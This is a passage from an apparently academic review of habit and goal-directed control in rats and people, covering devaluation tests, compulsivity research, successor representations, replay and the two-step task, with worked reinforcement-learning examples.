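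Each student practiced one response four times as much as another. In the first experiment, 50 students pressed in about 90% of the windows during training. In the test, they pressed in 38% of the windows for the overtrained response and 36% for the other. There was also no reliable difference in two further experiments, with 57 and 147 students. Students who kept pressing tended to still believe that pressing helped, so many of them were probably pursuing the reward because of a mistaken belief.

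Three days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new one, with a range from 18 to 254. Another possibility is that people do form habits in the laboratory but override them, since most of these tests give them plenty of time to think.

Experiments that limit this time have found effects of training. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which key to press for each symbol, then switched the keys for two symbols. People with several days of practice made more of the old responses than people with little practice, but only when they had to respond within about 600 milliseconds. Oh and Collins (2025), in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, got a similar result in a single session without forcing fast responses. Their participants learned the correct keys in one context,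 over either 200 or 600 trials, then learned a second context in which two of the keys were swapped. The longer-trained group showed a stronger bias towards the first context in responses made after 0.5 to 1 second, but the difference had almost disappeared in responses made after 2.5 to 3 seconds.

Much of that difference arose because the longer-trained group made fewer errors in the familiar context. Their increase in old responses in the new context was not significant by itself, and Oh and Collins excluded about half of the participants for poor engagement or failure to learn. Still, the two studies together suggest that people prepare a practiced response quickly and can cancel it if they have time. Neither study changed what an outcome was worth, so they don't show whether the practiced response depends on a cached value.

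### Devaluation that does not work

Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues also found that most people in both training groups barely changed how they pressed after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit, so more training would have no further effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues proposed in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that many of these people still wanted the food. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it immediately and might have been saving it for later. Others may have stopped eating early because they felt watched, or kept pressing because they were bored. All of these people would be acting for a goal, but the test would classify them as habitual.

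To check this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money. They trained 107 students to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both of which added to their pay. The students had either two blocks of training on one day or twelve over three days. The researchers then told them in a message that gold would reduce their pay.

The amount of training again made no significant difference to sensitivity. A statistical method that sorted students by how much they adjusted their pressing put 71 of the 107 in the more sensitive group, including 40 of the 52 with long training and 31 of the 55 with short training. If one day of training had already produced strong habits, most students should have been insensitive, and extra training should not have made them more flexible. Many students in the less sensitive group had also adjusted their pressing somewhat. Some students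 in that group never pressed for gold during the test, but they had pressed so little in training that their rate could hardly fall.

Students who still liked the gold adjusted less, with a correlation of 0.32 between how well the devaluation had worked and how much they adjusted. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Pool and Gera and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Weak devaluation therefore explains some of the apparent habits, but the correlations are modest, and ratings of liking are a rough measure of what someone wants. The 2026 study also had no comparison group that ate to satiety, so the switch to money may have changed more than the strength of the devaluation. For instance, people may think more carefully after an explicit warning about losing pay than after eating until they are full.

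### Why insensitivity is harder to interpret

A student who stops pressing for gold but keeps pressing for diamonds must have stored something about which reward goes with which picture or key. A single cached value for each key would not include that information. Sensitivity to devaluation is therefore good evidence that the outcome is represented in some form when the choice is made.

A devaluation effect is stronger evidence that the outcome affects the choice than of how it does so. Balleine and colleagues studied rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a drink. After one session with sugar solution as the reward, they made eight rats ill immediately and another eight after six hours, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. In the extinction test the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed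 the second action less than the other rats did, but they did not perform the first action less. Balleine and colleagues argue that an action close to the reward depends partly on signals that have come to predict the reward. These signals can lose their attraction when the rat no longer likes the sugar, even if the rat does not work out what the action will lead to.

Insensitivity to devaluation is much harder to interpret. The rats' first action looked like a habit because it did not change after illness. But when Balleine and colleagues let rats taste the sugar again before the test, the rats performed this action less too. This result fits both the standard explanation, that rats learn the sugar's new value by tasting it, and the rival proposal of Daw and colleagues, so the test can't show whether the action had been a habit.

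An aversion learned in one place can also fail to carry over to another. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice that had come to eat fewer pellets after illness pressed for them as often as mice without the aversion. Before interpreting this result, the researchers checked whether the aversion had generalized to the test chamber, because the mice might still have found the pellets acceptable there.

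Even when the devaluation works, an animal can fail the test because its habit is unusually strong or because its goal-directed control is unusually weak. An overtrained healthy rat and a moderately trained rat with prelimbic damage would both keep pressing, and the number of presses would not distinguish them.

### Devaluation and obsessive-compulsive disorder

This ambiguity matters most in research on compulsions. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash or check repeatedly while knowing that it serves no purpose, which resembles a habit that continues after its goal is gone. Claire Gillan and colleagues tested this comparison with the shock-avoidance task. After three training trials per cue, patients and healthy people did equally well when the experimenters disconnected one electrode. After another 30 trials per cue, the patients made more unnecessary responses to avoid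 the disconnected shock than the healthy group. The natural interpretation was that people with OCD form habits faster.

The five failures, which Gillan helped to report, weaken that interpretation. If up to 96 trials per cue do not make healthy people measurably more habitual, the task may be a poor measure of habit strength. De Wit and colleagues suggest that training may build similar habits in healthy people and people with OCD, but that people with OCD have more difficulty overriding them.

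Two other findings from Gillan's group also suggest weak goal-directed control, though the evidence is correlational. On the slips-of-action task, how badly patients did was related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome. If strong habits were the cause, it should have been related to how well they knew which response went with which cue, but it was not. In a brain-imaging study, patients who kept responding to avoid a devalued outcome had unusually high activity in the caudate, a region linked to goal-directed control. The researchers found no difference between patients and healthy people in the putamen, which is linked to habits.

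Vaghi and colleagues used contingency degradation and found that people with OCD pressed more than healthy people when the link between pressing and reward was weak, although they judged the link accurately. The team concluded that the patients' habits no longer reflected their knowledge. Molinero and colleagues point out that the extra pressing occurred mainly when ΔP, the measure of this link, was low but still positive. Pressing carried no penalty, so someone trying to get as many rewards as possible should press as much when ΔP is 0.3 as when it is 0.6. Extra pressing when ΔP was negative would have been better evidence of habit.

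### Habits without values

Even a genuine habit need not depend on cached values. The pairing of habits with model-free reinforcement learning rests largely on the fact that both predict insensitivity to devaluation, but so would any mechanism that ignores outcomes. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, propose one in which an action becomes a habit simply because the animal repeats it. In simplified form, each time an animal takes action a in situation s, its habit strength H changes as follows:

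H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α · (1 − H(s,a))

The strengths of the other actions in that situation shrink towards zero at the same rate. With α at 0.05, 20 presses raise the habit strength of pressing from 0 to 0.64, and 100 presses raise it to 0.99. The formula has the same form as the rule for cached values but contains no reward term. Reward affects habit strength only indirectly, because a separate goal-directed system learns which actions produce reward and chooses them at first, and the repetition then builds the habit. The more strongly an action affects reward, the more weight the model gives to the goal-directed system, which fits the finding that interval schedules encourage habits.

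This revives Watson's principles of frequency and recency. It also means that habitual control can be neither model-based nor model-free, where "model-free" means using values or preferences learned from reward.

An extinction test straight after devaluation can't separate the cached-value and repetition accounts of habit, since both predict that the animal will keep pressing at first. But in the cached-value account, each unrewarded press lowers the stored value of pressing, and once that value has settled during training, further training does not slow its later decline. In the repetition account, each press strengthens or maintains the habit, whether or not a reward follows. Miller and colleagues found that simulated rats with extensive training on one lever kept choosing it after it stopped delivering rewards.

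Some evidence from people also counts against equating habits with model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues describe studies that compared devaluation tests with the two-step task, a series of choices from which researchers estimate how much a person relies on model-based and on model-free control. People with higher model-based estimates were more sensitive to devaluation, but their model-free estimates were unrelated to it. This could be because habits do not depend on cached values, or because devaluation tests mainly measure goal-directed control and hardly detect habits.

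Contingency degradation could in principle help distinguish model-based from model-free control, because people experience the new arrangement for long enough to relearn cached values. A habit built by repetition should persist longer after more practice. In the experiments by Molinero and colleagues, students practiced one response four times as much as the other, but it did not persist longer. Either the students' goal-directed control overrode the habit, or three days of pressing a key did not produce one.

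## How stored predictions and replay can imitate planning

A rat that stops pressing for a devalued food must have some record of which food the lever produces, but it need not look ahead when it chooses. It could have stored a prediction of what usually follows the action, or revised its cached values after the devaluation by replaying old experience. An animal using either mechanism can pass latent learning and devaluation tests, so researchers have devised other tests to distinguish these mechanisms from planning.

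### Storing where each state leads

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation. For each state s, the learner stores an estimate M(s,s′) of how often it will go on to visit every state s′, with later visits discounted by γ. It stores the reward in each state, R(s′), separately, and combines the two when it needs a value:

V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) · R(s′)

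The learner acquires M in much the same way as cached values. After each step from s to s′, it updates all its predictions for s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α · [1ₛ + γ · M(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

The dot stands for every state in turn, and 1ₛ is 1 for s and 0 for all other states, which counts the current visit. The expression in brackets is a prediction error about visits rather than reward, so the learner can build up M in a maze with no food.

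Suppose state 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, where the reward is 10, while state 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, where the reward is 1. If γ is 0.9, M(1,5) and M(2,6) both converge to 0.81, because each reward is two steps away. State 1 is then worth 8.1 and state 2 is worth 0.81, so the learner prefers state 1.

The experimenter now starts the learner only at state 3 or 4 and swaps the rewards at 5 and 6. The learner updates its estimates of the two rewards and multiplies them by its old predictions, which are still accurate. It then switches to state 2 without having returned to either of the original starting states.

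If the experimenter instead swaps the transitions, so that state 3 leads to state 6 and state 4 leads to state 5, the learner corrects its predictions for 3 and 4. But the rule updates a state's predictions only when the learner leaves that state, so its predictions for 1 and 2 are now out of date. The learner still expects 1 to lead to the larger reward, so it wrongly chooses 1.

| | Cached values of 1 and 2 | Values from the successor representation | Planned values |
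|---|---|---|---|
| After training | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 |
| After the rewards at 5 and 6 swap | 8.1, 0.81 | 0.81, 8.1 | 0.81, 8.1 |
| After the transitions from 3 and 4 swap | 8.1, 0.81 | 8.1, 0.81 | 0.81, 8.1 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the successor learner's two values would be equal, at about 4.5, after one new run from each start. After a second run from each, state 2 would have the higher value.

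The successor representation makes choosing quick, because the learner only has to multiply and add. But it takes a lot of storage, since a world with 1,000 states needs a million predictions. Russek and colleagues doubt that this kind of learning is model-free, because M, the matrix of these predictions, is a sort of long-run transition model. The learner isn't planning either, because it never works out step by step where an action leads.

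### Latent learning from stored predictions

Russek and colleagues simulated a successor learner in a version of Tolman's latent learning task. They let it wander at random through an empty maze, then placed it directly at a reward so it could learn the reward's location. On its first trial from the maze's start, its values already favored the shortest path to the reward. A cached-value learner failed this test even when it could look one step ahead.

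However, the successor learner failed a detour task. It learned at a barrier that the way was blocked, but when it returned to the start, it still headed for the barrier. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of parameter settings, and none let a learner pass a test it had failed.

The predictions in M depend on how the learner behaved while acquiring them. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) uses this to explain why some kinds of exploration help rats more than others. In an experiment that Karn and Porter published in 1946, rats that had explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later appear learned faster than rats that had explored for as long but left the maze from wherever they happened to be. Both groups learned faster than rats that had not explored. In 1982,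 Sutherland and Linggard trained rats to find a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that had already been exposed to the wrong location were slower at first than newcomers, but soon overtook them.

Menezes and colleagues simulated these conditions with neural networks that estimate M. Their agents made 50 unrewarded runs and then 50 rewarded ones, in an open grid and in a 14-unit maze like Tolman and Honzik's. Agents that had explored found the goal sooner than agents that had not. Those whose exploration had always ended at the goal learned fastest, because their predictions already favored moves towards it before any reward was introduced. Agents that instead used replay to update cached values did not show these differences.

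Menezes and colleagues conclude that the differences depend on the specific properties of the successor representation. Their comparison does not fully support this conclusion, because they tested only one alternative and did not include a planner with an incomplete map. Their agent also used replay, and it learned poorly unless it repeatedly replayed a step from the goal to itself. They added this step to represent the time rats spend confined in the goal box, but acknowledge that it is unconventional.

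One of their simulations suggests a new experiment. When one-way doors guided exploration and were then removed, the successor agent mastered the maze within a strict time limit, while the replay agent did not benefit from the doors. Daub studied the effect of doors on rats in 1933 but did not include this condition.

### Changed rewards and changed transitions in people

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested 58 people on a task like the six-state example. The participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the transitions swapped, and said which starting picture they now preferred.

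On average, people's preferences moved 52% of the way to a complete reversal when the rewards had changed, and 45% of the way when the transitions had changed. In both cases, cached values alone predict no movement and perfect planning predicts a complete reversal. A mixture of the two could produce partial reversals, but they should be the same size in both cases. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine planning with a successor representation.

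The difference was statistically reliable but only seven percentage points. A learner that used only the successor representation would not have changed its preference after the transitions changed, so people must also have used a more flexible method.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen, 2024) reproduced the pattern without a separate successor representation. Its network stores each experience as a separate memory containing a picture, its reward and a context, which is a fading trace of the pictures before it. To evaluate a starting picture, the network retrieves the memory that best matches the picture and its context, adds that memory's reward to a running total, and uses the retrieved memory to find the next one.

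The network never erases old memories, so it sometimes retrieves an outdated one. The context makes this more likely after a change in transitions. Suppose the network has stepped from 1 to 3 in the six-state example. Its context still contains a trace of 1, which matches the original memory of reaching 5 through 1 and 3. The newer memory of reaching 6 has no trace of 1, because the later sequences started at 3. When only the rewards have changed, the same trace leads the network to the right state.

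Over 58 simulated runs, the network's preferences moved 52% of the way to a reversal after reward changes and 34% after transition changes. The network matched people's adjustment to reward changes but adjusted less than they did to transition changes. It also looks ahead when it chooses, so doing worse after transition changes doesn't show that someone relies on stored long-run predictions.

### Policy revaluation

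A successor learner can also fail when a change in reward makes a neglected action worth taking. Suppose state 4 in the example has a second exit, to an empty state 7. The learner has always gone from 4 to 6, so M(2,7) is close to zero. The experimenter now puts a reward of 50 in state 7 and lets the learner find it. A planner works out that state 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5 and switches to it. The successor learner multiplies the 50 by almost zero and continues to choose state 1. This test is called policy revaluation because the learner's predictions assume its old policy, meaning its old rule for which action to take in each state.

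Russek and colleagues proposed the test. In their simulations, a learner that assumed it would act as it had in the past failed the test, even if it recalculated M from one-step transitions before each choice. In a second experiment, Momennejad and colleagues found that people did worse at policy revaluation than at ordinary reward revaluation, as the successor representation predicts.

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, a study of 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at risky levels. Participants learned to navigate ten-state environments, set either in a virtual apartment with hidden cash or in a virtual bar with their favorite kind of drink. After 24 runs from the start, they made nine runs from later states, where a reward or a transition had changed. They then made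 five choices from the start without feedback.

People adapted much better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. After a transition change, low-risk drinkers in the apartment switched paths no more often than people did by mistake in a control condition where the best path stayed the same. But participants adapted to policy changes about as well as to other reward changes, which an ordinary successor learner should not do.

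Musial and colleagues considered two explanations. One is that people might have formed their predictions during the first four runs, when they had to try each of the four paths once and did not yet have a favorite. In the example, if the learner had used both exits from state 4 equally, M(2,7) would be 0.405. State 2 would then be worth about 20.7 after the change, and the learner would pass the test. The other is that people did plan, but learned changes in transitions more slowly than changes in rewards.

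Musial and colleagues favored the stored predictions, partly because that model fitted people's choices slightly better. People also chose faster after transition changes, in 552 milliseconds on average, compared with about 600 to 616 after the other changes, and the researchers argue that a planner would not speed up this way. But a planner that had failed to learn the new transitions would also find the choice easy, because its old path would still look clearly best. The researchers accept that their data don't settle the question, and suggest giving people more runs from the later states. A slow-learning planner would then improve after transition changes, while a successor learner would not.

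The study tested whether risky drinkers rely more on stored predictions, which could be a subtle kind of habit, and found that they did not. Both groups adapted less well to changed rewards in the bar than in the apartment. In the fitted models, this difference came from a greater reliance on cached values in the bar.

### Replay between choices

A learner can also update cached values while it is not acting. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a class of systems that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates a cached value and records the outcome in its model. It then picks earlier states and actions from memory, uses the model to simulate their results, and updates the cached values as if it had taken those steps again. When it has to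 act, it looks up the cached values, so "no planning intervenes between perception and action" (*Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*).

In the two-feeder maze, a rat that discovers the empty feeder from the left room still has a cached value of 9 for the left door. Replaying one step through that door lowers the value to 4.5, below the right door's 5.4, just as a real walk would. The rat then turns right on its first trial, as a planner would, without predicting anything at the start box. Replay can work without a transition model, because an agent can replay remembered steps instead of simulating new ones.

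Gershman, Markman and Otto, in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014), looked for signs of this process in people. Their task had four phases:

1. Participants made 20 unrewarded choices on a black screen, and learned that option A led to a green screen and option B to a blue one.
2. They made 20 more choices between A and B, with no second screen. A paid two cents and B paid one.
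3. They made 30 choices on the green and blue screens. The green options paid one or two cents, and the blue options paid 10 or 25.
4. They chose between A and B ten more times, without seeing what they earned.

In the last phase, the experimenters paid participants only for the choice between A and B, so a planner who understood this would stick with A. A cached-value learner without replay would also stick with A, because nobody had gone from B to the blue screen and then received the larger reward. A Dyna agent would start to favor B, because replay carries the value of the blue screen back to the option that leads there.

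To interfere with replay, the experimenters made some participants count high-pitched tones during the third phase. In other experiments, they gave people more trials or a rest, or moved the counting to the final choices.

| Experiment | Condition | Chose B in phase 2 | Chose B in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (119 people) | No counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | Counting in phase 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 2 (172 people) | Counting in phase 3, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
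| 2 | Counting in phase 3, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
| 3 (106 people) | Counting in phase 3, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Counting in phase 3, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4B (92 people) | No counting | 10% | 46% |
| 4B | Counting in phase 4 | 8% | 48% |

Counting during the third phase reduced the shift to B, but extra trials or three minutes of quiet piano music restored it. Counting during the final choices made no difference, as expected if people were looking up values they had already updated.

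Participants might instead have planned two steps ahead by mistake, because the opening instructions told them to consider both screens. Counting could then have reduced the shift to B by making it harder to learn the rewards in the third phase. In the first experiment, people who counted picked the better option in that phase 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the others. But people who counted for 50 trials shifted to B as much as those who did not count, even though they also learned the rewards less well. In experiment 4B, participants still chose B about half the time, although the instructions stated that pay did not depend on the second screen.

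The evidence suggests replay but doesn't prove it. Looking two steps ahead is easy when every transition is certain, so counting tones may not have been hard enough to disrupt planning. People could also have used the rest period to think the problem through deliberately. Gershman and colleagues say their results rule out only the simplest versions of the rival accounts.

A successor learner would also shift to B, because it would have learned in the first phase that B leads to the blue screen. But it would not need a rest to do so, so the benefit of resting is better evidence for replay than the shift itself. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested the same idea with 24 people, who played a thief choosing which buildings to rob.

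### Manipulations that separate the mechanisms

Russek and colleagues also simulated a learner that combines the two mechanisms by using replay to update its successor representation. Their simulations and reasoning lead to these predictions for the first choice after a change:

| Mechanism | Reward change | Transition change | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | fails | fails | fails |
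| Cached values with replay | passes after enough replay | passes after enough replay | passes after enough replay |
| Successor representation | passes | fails | fails |
| Successor representation recalculated before each choice | passes | passes | fails |
| Successor representation with replay | passes even without replay | passes after enough replay | passes after enough replay |
| Planning | passes | passes | passes |

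An ordinary reward change therefore cannot distinguish planning from a successor representation, or from cached values with enough replay. Most latent learning and devaluation experiments have this limitation. Passing a transition-change test rules out a simple successor learner. Failing is harder to interpret, because a planner may also fail if it learns the new transition slowly or retrieves an old memory. Successor learners also do not always show the predicted pattern of failures. In simulations by Musial and colleagues, standard successor learners showed it only when they discounted future rewards heavily, and with weak discounting they failed every kind of revaluation.

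Changing rewards or transitions cannot separate planning from replay if the subject has enough time between the change and the test, so experimenters also have to vary the timing. Shortening the interval, or filling it with a demanding task, should hurt a learner that depends on replay but not a planner. Time pressure or a distracting task at the moment of choice should instead hurt the planner, because planning takes longer than looking up a stored value.

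However, removing the rest period may not prevent replay. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports human brain recordings in which a backward replay signal appeared 160 milliseconds after a reward. The signal was associated with learning the value of a path the person had not taken. Replay this fast could fit between ordinary trials.

It is harder for replay to imitate planning when the task changes from one trial to the next. In *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, people switched between trials with one move and trials with two. The two kinds of trial could require different first moves from the same place. A Dyna agent would need a separate set of cached values for each and a way to switch between them on demand, which may be more than any version of Dyna in the brain could do. In revaluation experiments, replay has much more time to change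 a preference because several minutes can separate the phases.

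## The two-step task and how it is scored

Most of the tests described so far yield only a few informative choices per subject, because a cached-value learner soon makes the same choices as a planner. The two-step task gives people new evidence about rewards on every trial, so one person can supply about 200 informative choices in a session. Daw and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and it has become the standard measure of model-based control in people.

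On each trial, a person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to screen X and B usually leads to screen Y. These common transitions happen 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, a rare transition takes the person to the other screen. These probabilities never change. Each screen shows its own pair of symbols. The person picks one and wins either money or nothing. Each of these four symbols has its own chance of paying out, which drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning which is best.

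Daw and colleagues told participants that the transition probabilities were fixed and that each first-stage symbol led mainly to one screen, but did not tell them which screen. Participants also practiced for 50 trials with different symbols. The task therefore mainly tests whether people use a transition model, not whether they can discover one unaided.

### One trial under two kinds of learner

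Suppose every symbol starts with a value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.5. A person chooses A, a rare transition leads to screen Y, and the symbol they choose there gives a reward of 1.

A learner that directly reinforces the first choice adds half of the prediction error to A's cached value, raising it from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. B's value is still 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

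A planner raises the value of the rewarded symbol on screen Y to 0.75. It then works out the value of each first choice from the best symbol on each screen:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The planner switches to B, because B is the more reliable way back to screen Y.

After an unrewarded trial, the planner's next choice also depends on the other symbol on the screen. If that symbol is still worth 0.5, the planner can pick it next time, so the screen loses no value. In the table below, each screen therefore has one symbol worth 0.5, which the person picks, and one worth 0.25. This assumption doesn't change the calculations for rewarded trials.

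Real choices are also somewhat random. Researchers usually model this with a softmax rule, which here gives the chance of staying with A as:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [Q(A) − Q(B)]))

A higher β means that the learner picks the better option more consistently. With β at 5, the predictions are:

| Last trial, after choosing A | Reinforced values of A and B | Chance of staying | Planned values of A and B | Chance of staying |
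|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | 78% | 0.675, 0.575 | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.75, 0.5 | 78% | 0.575, 0.675 | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | 22% | 0.325, 0.425 | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.25, 0.5 | 22% | 0.425, 0.325 | 62% |

For the reinforcement learner, stay probability depends only on reward, which statisticians call a main effect of reward. For the planner, the effect of reward reverses after a rare transition, which is an interaction between reward and transition. The usual model-based score measures the size of this interaction:

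score = (stay after common reward − stay after rare reward) − (stay after common non-reward − stay after rare non-reward)

The reinforcement learner in the table scores zero, and the planner scores nearly 50 percentage points. A positive score is the task's behavioral signature of planning, although some strategies that involve no planning can also produce one.

### The hybrid model and the first results

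Stay probabilities use only the previous trial. To use a person's whole history of choices and rewards, researchers fit a model that runs both learners side by side and mixes their values:

Q(A) = w · Q_planned(A) + (1 − w) · Q_cached(A)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure cached-value learner. With w at 0.39, A has a value of 0.68 and B has a value of 0.57 in the trial above. The person would then have about a 64% chance of staying with A, between the planner's 38% and the cached-value learner's 78%. The weight applies only to the first choice, since both learners use the same values for the symbols on the second screen.

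The cached-value learner has another parameter, λ, which sets how much of the final reward's prediction error reaches the first choice directly. In the worked trial, A's cached value becomes 0.5 + 0.25λ. At λ = 1 it rises to 0.75, as before. At λ = 0 it stays at 0.5, because the reward updates only the second symbol's value, which can change A's value on a later trial, much as food in the two-feeder maze affected the door only on a later run. Most versions of the model also include a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward.

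In the 2011 study, 17 people each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. As a group, they showed both a main effect of reward and an interaction. The effect of reward was reliably positive in 14 people and the interaction in 10, and seven people showed both. The median w was 0.39. Daw and colleagues estimated that the hybrid model best described about half of the population, and that a pure cached-value learner came second, at 18%. The study therefore supports a mixture of strategies on average, but not in every person.

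The scans showed a similar mixture. Activity in the ventral striatum tracks reward prediction errors, which researchers had generally assumed came from a model-free learner. Daw and colleagues found that errors calculated partly from planned values fit the activity better. This activity also reflected planned values more strongly in people whose choices gave a higher w.

This was surprising because a planner doesn't need reward prediction errors of this kind to learn the transitions and immediate rewards. Daw and colleagues suggested that planned values might help train cached ones. The brain could then store the results of planning and act on them later without planning again, much as Dyna does with simulated experience. But the scans measured blood oxygen, so they could not show whether the signal came from dopamine neurons, which many researchers think carry prediction errors.

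A fixed w also assumes that the two kinds of value simply add up. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (Lei and Solway, 2022) tested this assumption on four datasets. The more the gap between the options' planned values differed from the gap between their cached values, the less people relied on planning and the more evidence they needed before choosing. A person's w is therefore an average over trials on which the balance may differ.

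### Why planning earns so little

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated learners on the original task with values of w from 0 to 1, across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness. A higher w brought almost no extra reward anywhere in that range, even though planning takes effort. Akam, Costa and Dayan had already found that the best possible planner earned no more than the best possible model-free learner.

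Kool and colleagues traced the problem to five features of the task, and changed each of them:

| Original task | Why planning gains little | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of reward stay between 25% and 75% | Two symbols differ by only about 17 percentage points on average | Wider range of rewards |
| Chances drift slowly | Cached values have time to keep up | Faster drift |
| 30% of transitions are rare | A planner often lands on the screen it was avoiding | Certain transitions |
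| Each second screen offers two symbols | Both screens probably offer something good, so reaching the better one matters less | One option on each screen |
| Each choice wins or wins nothing | One outcome reveals little about an option's current value | Points equal to the option's current value |

No single change made much difference. Together, they made the relationship between w and reward about 230 times stronger in the simulations.

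The redesigned task has no rare transitions, so it tests for planning differently. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple planet. On each planet, an alien gives between −4 and 5 points. If a planner takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and earns many points, they will immediately favor the red-bound ship in the second pair as well. A cached-value learner will not, because that trial taught them nothing about the second pair's ship.

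Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online, gave 207 of them the original task and 199 the new one, and analyzed data from 381. The median w was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. The correlation between w and reward, adjusted for how generous each person's options were, was 0.10 in the original task and 0.55 in the new one. In the new task, predicted reward rose from 0.58 points per trial for a pure model-free learner to 1.25 for a pure planner, while in the original it stayed at about 0.52.

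Someone who plans little in the original task, and so has a low w, may therefore be sensibly saving effort, or may never have discovered whether planning helps. Kool and colleagues suggest that this could explain why experimenters had found several ways to reduce w but hardly any to raise it. Evidence for a mixture of strategies was weaker in their sample than in the 2011 study. One standard measure of fit favored the hybrid model for the original task, but another, which penalizes extra parameters more heavily, favored a purely model-free one.

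The redesign makes stay probabilities harder to interpret. A high reward often means that a planet has been giving high rewards for some time, so a model-free learner may already favor the ship in each pair that goes there. Researchers therefore have to rely on the fitted w. The higher w also doesn't prove that people planned more because planning earned them more points. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic transitions or the risk of losing points might have encouraged planning on their own.

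Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, avoided that problem by giving everyone the same final task. They had 140 students play the spaceship task for 125 trials. For half of them, the starting pair changed on 80% of trials, which rewards planning because students constantly need to apply what they learned from one pair to the other. For the other half, the pair stayed the same on 80% of trials. In the next 125 trials, the pair changed half the time for everyone. The first group then relied modestly more on planning than the second, by 0.4 standard deviations. This suggests that people can learn from experience whether planning is worthwhile, without being told that the pattern matters.

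### Working-memory load and practice

If planning requires mental effort, a distracting task should interfere with it. Otto and colleagues reported in *The Curse of Planning* (2013) that people relied more on model-free learning while doing a second, demanding task.

Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, repeated the experiment and added practice. While choosing between the first two symbols, people also saw two digits of different sizes. At the end of the trial, they said which digit had been physically larger or which had the higher value. Among 22 people new to the task, the digits lowered w by 0.12. As this group practiced with the digits over three days, their w on trials with digits rose by 0.32. Another 23 people first practiced the two-step task without the digits for two days, and adding the digits then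 made no difference to their w.

These results are evidence against treating effort as a defining feature of planning. But practice may also have changed when people planned. Economides and colleagues point out that a trained person could calculate the best next choice at the end of each trial and store the answer. On the next trial, the person would only have to recall it, and the digit task would hardly interfere with that.

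Load affected more than planning, since even trained people learned more slowly from recent rewards and chose more randomly when they had to remember the digits. Economides and colleagues did not detect a clear model-free influence under load, but they could not show that it had weakened. A fall in w means that planning had less influence relative to cached values. It does not by itself show that people relied more on habits.

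Practice without a second task seems to change the balance less. In Economides and colleagues' experiment, w rose by 0.11 after the first day and then leveled off. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* (2019) reports that repeated training left the balance roughly stable, although people's learning rates fell.

### Compulsivity

People can do the two-step task online in one session, which makes it useful for studying mental health in large samples. Devaluation experiments had left it unclear whether people with compulsions have unusually strong habits or unusually weak goal-directed control. The interaction score measures only goal-directed control.

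Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, tested 548 people online without selecting them for any diagnosis. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about OCD symptoms had model-based scores that were 14% lower on average, after adjusting for age, gender and IQ. This result was only just statistically significant. Symptoms of depression and anxiety showed no such relationship.

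A second sample of 1,413 people gave the same result for OCD symptoms, and similar results for eating disorders, impulsivity and alcohol addiction. Because symptoms overlap, Gillan and colleagues looked for patterns in the answers to all 209 questions, without using the task results. They found three groups of symptoms, which they labeled anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behavior and intrusive thought. Only the last predicted less planning, with a 17% lower planning score for each standard deviation increase in those symptoms.

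Goal-directed planning is more closely related to compulsive symptoms than to diagnosis. *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* (2019) covers 285 patients with OCD, generalized anxiety disorder or both. Patients who reported more compulsivity planned less, whatever their diagnosis, but patients with OCD did not plan less than the others. This could help explain why comparisons between people with OCD and healthy people have not shown whether the deficit is specific to OCD.

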